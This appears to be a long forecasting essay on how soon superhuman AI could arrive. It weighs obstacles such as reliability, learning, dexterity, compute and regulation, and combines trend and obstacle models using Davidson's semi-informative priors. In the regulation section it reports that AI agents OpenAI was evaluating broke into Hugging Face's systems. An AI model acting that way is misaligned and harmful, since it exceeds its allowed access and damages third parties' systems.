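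That doesn't explain the results for reliable work. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can quickly check its work, but one running a laboratory alone for a year needs to be far more reliable.

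### Learning quickly from little data

Hassabis and Brooks both count learning on the job among the missing abilities. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, gives this gap as the main reason to expect a long wait. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn fast from little data. By this definition, a system with many skills that stay fixed after training isn't generally intelligent, however many tests it passes.

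The essay's main example is AlphaStar, which played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself to reach the top league. A human professional gets there with at most 23 years of practice, even assuming, absurdly, 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. It also stopped learning after training, and some of its opponents suspected that players had worked out how to beat it.

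The essay argues that more computing can't close this gap. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For many skills, the training data also doesn't exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for instance, and no one has filmed thousands of hours of people using an obscure factory tool. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1%.

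Two of its arguments have weakened. One was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field, but by 2026 they had done so in mathematics. The other, the AlphaStar comparison, measures how much experience the program needed, not how many years the training took. Many copies of the program played at once, and training took 44 days. Slow learning delays superhuman AI only where developers can't simulate a task or collect enough examples, as with therapy or the factory tool.

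The central claim still stands. A language model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that models are getting better at this, but it keeps only saved notes afterwards. Relying on those notes is not learning in the ordinary sense, just as an employee who had to reread a file every morning to remember the job would not be learning it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a mind needs a model of the physical world, learned largely by observation, and that text contains too little of what a small child learns by looking around. The best reply comes from Genewein and colleagues, who argue that developers have already added reinforcement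 learning, tools and long chains of reasoning to the original language models, and may add what is still missing in the same way, without starting again. Genewein and colleagues accept that some faults, such as the poor match between the models' confidence and their accuracy, could require a larger change.

Even if LeCun is right, it doesn't follow that superhuman AI is centuries away. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that 2025 had six times as many AI research teams as 2012 and more than 20 times the private investment. A search for another approach would therefore be faster now than in 2012, though not in proportion to the added teams and money, because many of the teams try similar things.

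*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* estimates how long the delay could be if learning stays slow. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) It assumes that AI systems gain lasting skills only when the next model is trained, which takes weeks or months. In this scenario, AI systems can run that process themselves by 2028 to 2032, but growth in the chip supply slows at about the same time. Within two or three years, the AI systems make robots useful for general work, and industry takes another three to five years to switch to building them. Robots then build more robots and factories, doubling capacity every year. By 2044 to 2050, there is 1,000 times as much computing power, so research that would have taken centuries takes months.

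The post presents this as an upper limit and gives a 50% chance that AI progress takes off by 2032. On its assumptions, slow learning adds about 20 years. Its assumption about robots is the weakest. If Brooks is right about robot hands, robots won't be ready for general work in the early 2030s, and the upper limit no longer holds.

### Driving

Brooks based his 2019 argument on the slow progress of driverless cars. Second Thoughts' 2023 blog post *The AI Progress Paradox* explains why such problems take longer than people expect. Engineers discover the full size of the problem only as they solve its first parts. Nobody learns how a car copes with blowing rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it can't drive far enough to meet many fire crews until it can cope with rubbish. Hardly anyone foresaw that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The post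 predicts that human-level AI will also take longer than people expect, and puts it decades away.

When the post appeared, driverless cars were still "not ready for prime time". By spring 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and it has expanded since. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million driverless miles with insurance records for human drivers and found about 90% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. Waymo has an interest in that result, but the comparison uses actual claims.

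The cars still work only in chosen areas and with remote help, so Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years could prove right for cars that can drive anywhere. The first large public service came much sooner, about 17 years after the 2007 contest that set off commercial development. Developers did face unforeseen situations, but in that time they worked through enough of them to open a service in several cities.

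### Hands and touch

Brooks's strongest current argument is about dexterity. Today's AI learned from huge stores of text and pictures, but nobody has a comparable way to record, store and share what fingers feel. Start-ups hope to train humanoid robots on video of people at work, but video doesn't record touch, so Brooks doesn't expect these robots to match human dexterity. His students have built many robot hands, and his companies have shipped tens of thousands of robot arms. He also says he wouldn't go within three feet of a walking humanoid, because machines that powerful are dangerous when they fall.

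Other roboticists told the Deccan Herald that developers can add touch sensors, or record what a robot's own joints and motors register while a person operates it remotely. It is unclear whether either method is cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi of the robot maker Agility Robotics replied that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without matching human hands. That should matter to an investor, but it doesn't resolve the problem for a forecaster whose definition of human-level AI includes every job. One $20,000 home robot announced for 2026 relied on the maker's staff to control it remotely for tasks it had not learned.

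Brooks predicts that today's humanoids will be gone and mostly forgotten in 15 years. He expects later robots to have wheels and several arms, and to work beside people. His public prediction about robots therefore extends only to about 2040, so a 300-year estimate needs other evidence for the centuries after that. If superhuman AI is defined by cognitive tasks alone, dexterity is also irrelevant unless Brooks is right that intelligence grows out of contact with the physical world.

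### Chips, power and money

Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines starts with his estimate that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely. He asks when AI might bring in that much, using the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, as a guide. If that revenue keeps growing exponentially, the answer is seven or eight years. But from early 2023 until he wrote in 2025, Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil considers the linear projection far too pessimistic, and his median of 20 years is much closer to the exponential one.

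Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than a straight line. It reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Annualized revenue had been rising by about $50 billion a quarter. Erdil could still be right about the longer run. He points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the crash.

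He also expects AI to need a lot of computing for the work that remains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and perhaps 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He infers that on the hardest jobs AI will at first need at least as much computing as a human brain, which he puts at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. By that estimate, all human brains together perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, or 1/2,500 as many.

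How long it takes to close that gap depends on spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold. If both rates lasted, the chips would match the brains in about six years, but they probably won't last. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that growth rate, their spending would pass $10 trillion a year in under five years, and Erdil treats $10 trillion as a generous limit for the whole world.

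Physical supply may tighten first. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* points to the limited number of people skilled enough to build the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It forecasts that growth will weaken from 2028 and more sharply from 2032, when old chips will be retired almost as fast as new ones arrive. One reader replied that manufacturers will respond to the shortage by adding capacity, and that Google and Chinese firms also make AI chips. Genewein and colleagues add that moving data between thousands of chips can take longer than the calculations. Electricity has not stopped construction so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site at about 946 megawatts, well short of the 10 gigawatts or more that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

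These limits give good reason to expect slower growth in the 2030s, but a wait of centuries would require growth to almost stop.

### Regulation and deliberate slowdown

Chalmers thought people's unwillingness was the most likely obstacle to superintelligence, and Barnett allowed three to ten years for regulation. Genewein and colleagues describe how a serious accident could turn the public against AI and lead governments to make further scaling politically or legally impossible, even though it is technically feasible. Rivalry between countries works against such restrictions.

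The events of 2026 were a mild test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

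After the break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but later released GPT-6.2 Astra. So far, deliberate delays have lasted only weeks or months. They are weak evidence of what would happen after a much worse accident, and a treaty between the United States and China could stop the largest training runs for as long as both governments kept to it.

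### AI that speeds up AI research

All these delays depend on how fast research goes, and AI now does part of that research. The best outside evidence is METR's finding, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The finding covers only well-defined tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It also saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

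Some of this evidence is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was ambiguous, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings, including one he summarised as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

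OpenAI's own figures show heavy use of AI in research but a modest effect on progress. For each researcher, agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 29% of those that involve building environments to train or test models. Staff said that most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people. By OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14, despite a roughly elevenfold increase in agents' working time.

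Other researchers doubt that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough". The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

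Erdil says the effect might stay small because researchers need computing power and data for experiments as well as ideas, so a million extra AI researchers would soon run short of chips. He gives about a 10% chance that algorithms will start to improve ten times faster within a decade without a large increase in computing. Genewein and colleagues accept that experiments take time but doubt that the effect of so many researchers would be small. According to economists they cite, keeping chips improving at the same pace takes 18 times as many researchers now as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years, but a little over a year of growth in effective computing at current rates would be enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers.

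Evaluation is a subtler limit, because any system that improves itself must be able to tell whether a change helped. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to measure general ability above human level. METR found that AI couldn't design a single useful test, which suggests that AI won't solve this problem soon.

Some observers expect AI to become fully self-improving anyway. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong. He reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models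 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

If AI keeps research moving twice as fast as it otherwise would, an obstacle that would have taken a century to overcome will take 50 years. But the speedup will probably be uneven. AI helps most with algorithms and chip design, where it can test ideas on a computer. It can't do much to speed up collecting touch data, building a chip factory or passing a law.

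### The state of each obstacle

In the table, "standing" means AI has made little measured progress against the obstacle, and "not measurable" means no current evidence shows how much delay to expect.

| Obstacle | State in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and abstract puzzles | Largely overcome | Near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier; 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness |
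| Forming new concepts from raw experience | Not measurable | No agreed test |
| Long tasks without help | Partly overcome | About a working week on METR's tasks, but only minutes at 80% reliability on real work |
| Judgement in open-ended work | Standing | No useful AI-designed tests at METR; no model up to employee standard at Epoch AI |
| Lasting learning from little data | Standing | Models learn within a task but don't keep the skill without notes or retraining |
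| Driving | Partly overcome | Large paid services in chosen areas, with remote help |
| Human-level dexterity | Standing | Little touch data; robots still depend on remote operators for some tasks |
| Chips, power and money | Partly overcome | Supply has grown fast so far, but spending can't keep rising at this pace |
| Regulation and deliberate slowdown | Not measurable | Pauses of weeks so far; a worse accident or a treaty could change that |
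| Dependence on human AI researchers | Partly overcome | Agents complete almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, but people supply most of the main ideas |

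## How can trend and obstacles be weighed in one estimate?

A forecaster who sees some merit in both 80 and 300 years can treat each as a model, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. The trend model has a median wait of 80 years, and the obstacle model has a median of 300. Combining them requires a probability for every year from each model, which a median alone doesn't provide.

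### From a date to a yearly chance

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of arrival in every year of waiting. If the median wait is M years, the chance of arrival within t years is

1 − 2<sup>−t/M</sup>

If superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive in any year until it does, a median of 80 years means a 0.86% chance each year and a 23% chance within 30 years. A median of 300 years means a 0.23% chance each year, which still leaves about a 7% chance that it arrives within 30 years, by the mid-2050s.

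Other assumptions give a similar median but very different chances of early arrival. In the example of four obstacles in series, the median was 280 years and superhuman AI could not arrive in the first 80.

### Hanson on uneven progress

Hanson thinks that assuming a constant yearly chance of AI arriving greatly overstates the risk in the early years. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance every year only if AI arrived in a single leap. If progress takes many small steps, the wait will be close to its average, perhaps 10% shorter or longer, and an early surprise is very unlikely.

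If superhuman AI requires several steps instead of one, an early arrival is much less likely for the same median. Suppose it takes ten successive steps with the same constant hazard rate, and the median time to complete all ten is 80 years. The chance of finishing within 30 years is then about 0.4%, compared with 23% for a single step with the same median. If the median for the ten steps is 300 years, the chance is about one in 12 million.

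Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from several fields. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a similarly small share of all citations. In a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but he thinks computing had seen similar ones over the previous 70 years.

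*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* replies that citation statistics can't rule out a sudden arrival. The post gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, so progress looks gradual in hindsight, but beforehand nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. Hanson says that citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as everywhere else, so the pattern is compatible with surprises like Perelman's.

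Small steps can also add up to a sudden change in results, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* Like Xu and Shulman, MIRI points to the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, which it attributes to humans having crossed some threshold. In Hanson's account of human evolution, modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking allowed people to accumulate culture. That supports his claim that the steps were small, but he concedes much of MIRI's point because he too describes the outcome as crossing a threshold.

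The central dispute is whether anyone knows how many steps are left. Hanson agrees that people with no idea how close they are would have to treat the arrival date as fairly random. In the ten-step example, each step takes about eight years on average. If the number of remaining steps is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, the chance of finishing within 30 years rises from 0.4% to 36%, and the median falls to about 42 years.

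Hanson believes we know more than that. He would argue that if AI took 70 years to get halfway, it is unlikely to cover the other half in five. He relies on people with long experience of many kinds of AI problem to judge that AI is not nearly there, and in 2019 he said he would be very surprised to hear any of them say "We're almost there." Hassabis, who has led DeepMind since 2010, now says something close to it, although he also has a company to promote. Experienced people can also be too pessimistic. MIRI recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away.

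Yudkowsky guesses that superhuman AI needs between zero and two more ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Nobody can check that guess or Hanson's. Hanson's argument is a good reason to lower the early chances in the obstacle model, but only as far as one trusts his claim that many steps remain.

### Mixing the two models

If the two models get equal weight, the chance of arrival by any year is the average of their chances. With constant hazard rates, the combined median is about 145 years. By then the trend model gives a 72% chance of arrival and the obstacle model 28%, which average 50%. Averaging the two medians, 80 and 300 years, would give 190 years, which is too high because most of the early arrivals come from the trend model.

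Now suppose both models made a prediction about some milestone before its deadline. The trend model gave it a 50% chance and the obstacle model 5%. If AI reaches the milestone in time, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of those two chances:

new odds = old odds × (50% / 5%) = 1 × 10 = 10

If success comes by the deadline, the weights become 91% for the trend model and 9% for the obstacle model, and the median falls to about 88 years. Failure by the deadline has a 50% chance under the trend model and a 95% chance under the obstacle model, so it would lower the trend model's weight to 34% and raise the median to about 183 years.

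The result depends heavily on the 5%. Someone whose doubts are mainly about dexterity and lasting learning, like Brooks, might have given a mathematics milestone 40%. The same success would then move the median only from 145 years to 134. A forecaster who sets these probabilities after the event can get almost any answer, which is why dated predictions are useful.

A second success at the same odds would make the weights 99 to 1 if the two milestones were independent, but often they aren't. If one advance in training raised the scores on both a mathematics test and a puzzle test, the first result provided most of the evidence, and multiplying by ten again would count that evidence twice.

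The continuing absence of superhuman AI is much weaker evidence. If the two models started with equal weights, thirty more years without it would shift them only to 45% for the trend model and 55% for the obstacle model, because the expected wait is longer than that under both.

### Adding a shorter model

The median of this mixture is at least 80 years whatever the weights. The chance of arrival within 80 years is 50% under the trend model and 17% under the obstacle model, so any weighted average of the two is at most 50%. A forecaster who considers only these models therefore rules out a median of 20 or 40 years before looking at any evidence.

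MIRI's forecast is a reason to add a third model to the mixture. Its researchers would not be surprised by superhuman AI in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They say they have no formal method for calculating a year, so this model rests on a judgement about recent progress. That is a reason to be cautious about how much weight to give it, but the obstacle model also rests on judgement.

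Suppose the short model has a median of ten years, starts with a weight of 20%, and gave the milestone a 90% chance. The other two models start with 40% each. The table compares the results.

| Estimate | Median wait in years | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 30 years | Wait of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model alone | 80 | 4% | 23% | 42% |
| Obstacle model alone | 300 | 1% | 7% | 79% |
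| Trend and obstacle, equal weights | 145 | 3% | 15% | 61% |
| The same, after the milestone | 88 | 4% | 21% | 45% |
| All three, weighted 20/40/40 | 94 | 8% | 29% | 49% |
| The same, after the milestone | 28 | 15% | 51% | 25% |

Giving the short model a 20% weight lowers the median from 145 years to 94 before any evidence arrives. The milestone then raises that weight to 45% and lowers the median to 28 years. Someone who left out the short model would go from 145 years to 88 on the same evidence, and might consider that a large revision.

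If AI had missed the milestone, the short model's weight would also have fallen the most, from 20% to 3%, and the median would have risen to about 172 years. Anyone who adds a model after seeing the evidence should give it the weight it deserved beforehand and then update it like the others. This is hard to do honestly, because a model devised afterwards will fit what has already happened.

### Laplace's rule of succession

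The weights and medians have to start somewhere. One approach uses almost no information about AI, only how long people have tried and failed to build it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the formula for a different question, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of success in each trial is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next m trials is then

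m / (n + m + 1)

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied this to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed trial gives 64 failures by 2020. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16/81, or about 20%.

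Under this rule, the median wait is about as long as the time already spent, so after 70 failed years it is another 71 years. Applying the rule in 2026 therefore gives a date in the 2090s, close to the 80-year forecast, even though the rule uses no information about computers.

Davidson thinks the rule is badly wrong for this purpose. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance becomes 99%. He gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule implies it will last about another month, but we know most buildings last much longer.

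### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to let forecasters choose the chance of success in the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, a simple version of his formula for success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and preferred a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The central value gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of AGI by 2036.

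The same formula gives a median wait of N + n − 1 years, or 363 years from 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the median wait is 163 years. So someone who counts only calendar years and considers AGI a very hard project can reach a date centuries away without listing any obstacles.

Years may be the wrong unit for counting trials, because AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. So Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

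| Unit of trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The later start matters because it excludes most of the failures. On this view, computers in the 1960s were so weak that we can learn little from researchers' lack of success then. Davidson gave a late start half the weight for computing power, even in the central and high columns.

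He then combined the rules, giving 30% weight to each unit and 10% to AGI being impossible, and updated these weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

Critics often object that the starting date and the unit of trial decide the answer. This is true of Laplace's rule. Moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 7% to 43%, and counting each researcher's year as a trial gives 71%. Davidson reduces the effect by assuming low chances of success on the first trial, but his central estimate still almost quadruples when he replaces calendar years with computing power.

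A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, went further, denying that AI research has any clear "first trial" and calling the method "useless". Davidson's partial answer is that a forecaster can set the starting chance by asking about a longer period, such as the first 20 years of research. Switching from years to months then makes almost no difference. But the result still depends largely on what the forecaster assumes at the start. A first-year chance of 1/300 amounts to saying in 1956 that AGI has even odds of arriving within about 300 years, and the next 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1/364.

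Davidson concludes from this that decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence for a very late date, and that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must either have expected it to take centuries from the start or have other evidence.

Davidson also tested a version in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, as in Hanson's argument. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as in the simple version. The yearly chance started much lower than in the simple version, passed it after about 50 years, and then stayed within a factor of two of it. AI research is now 70 years old, so Hanson's reason for ignoring early risk is much weaker, unless we know that many steps remain. Davidson deliberately left out any such knowledge.

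Davidson's forecast for computing power needs updating. He assumed in his central case that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036 and that computation would become 100 times cheaper. Together these imply about 22,000 times the computation used for GPT-3. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured, developers would reach that level in just over six years instead of 16. Under the computing-power rule, many more trials have therefore already failed, which lowers the chance that each new one succeeds, but new trials are also coming much faster than he expected.

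### Room for late dates

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put a 20% probability on after 2100 or never, which can be used to check any mixture of models. The trend model with a constant hazard rate gives 53% for after 2100, and the obstacle model gives 84%. A forecaster who agrees with the 20% can therefore give the obstacle model a weight of at most about 24%, and only if the other models put no probability after 2100.

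The panel's AGI is an easier target than superhuman AI, so a somewhat larger share for late dates would be reasonable.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should have broad timelines, meaning forecasts spread over a wide range of years. One reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that very few of these people see things more clearly than they do, which must often be false. Ord also points out that even forecasters known for early dates have wide ranges. When he wrote in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. According to a reader of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ended in 2195.

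Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% range runs from three years to 100 years. That range includes 80 years, and 300 years falls in the last tenth of his forecast.

He suspects that many disputes are between people describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, but both can be right under the same probability distribution. That can't explain the whole gap between medians of 80 and 300 years, but it may explain some arguments over whether centuries are "possible".

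Expert disagreement is weaker support for a wide range of dates when the experts have seen different evidence or are forecasting different things. Even when a wide range is credible, Ord warns, uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to choose whichever date they like within it.

An academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected to combining everything into a single probability. We give 50% to both a coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias, but we are much more confident in the figure for the fair coin. Similarly, a median of 145 years doesn't show that it comes from two models whose own medians are both far from 145.

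Whether someone goes by the average across models or tries to limit their worst regret can change what they decide to do. In an example Davidson gave in reply, preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Suppose AGI is near in one of five equally weighted models and far away in the rest. Preparing is then worth 0.6 on average, so someone who goes by the average won't prepare. But the wrong choice loses 2 if AGI is near and only 1 if it is far away, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret will prepare. Publishing the weights along with the median lets readers apply either rule.

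### A checklist

Before combining forecasts in this way, it helps to check four things.

1. **Definition.** All the models must forecast the same thing. If the trend concerns desk work and the obstacles concern robots, their mixture answers neither question, and it is better to make a separate estimate for each.
2. **Dependence between obstacles.** If one discovery could remove several obstacles, the obstacle model should include the possibility that they all disappear together.
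3. **Double counting.** A milestone that has already raised the trend model's weight shouldn't also shorten that model's median, unless it shows something new about the pace. An obstacle that already slowed the measured trend shouldn't add its full delay again.
4. **The next five years.** The short model gives superhuman AI a 29% chance within five years, the trend model 4% and the obstacle model 1%. Five years without it would reduce the short model's weight from 45% to 38% but barely change the balance between the other two. To tell those apart by 2031, forecasters need to write down now how likely each model makes some smaller steps, such as an AI that keeps what it learns on the job without notes or retraining, or a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen with no remote operator. If both models give every such step the same chance, nothing that happens before 2031 can favour 80 years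 over 300.
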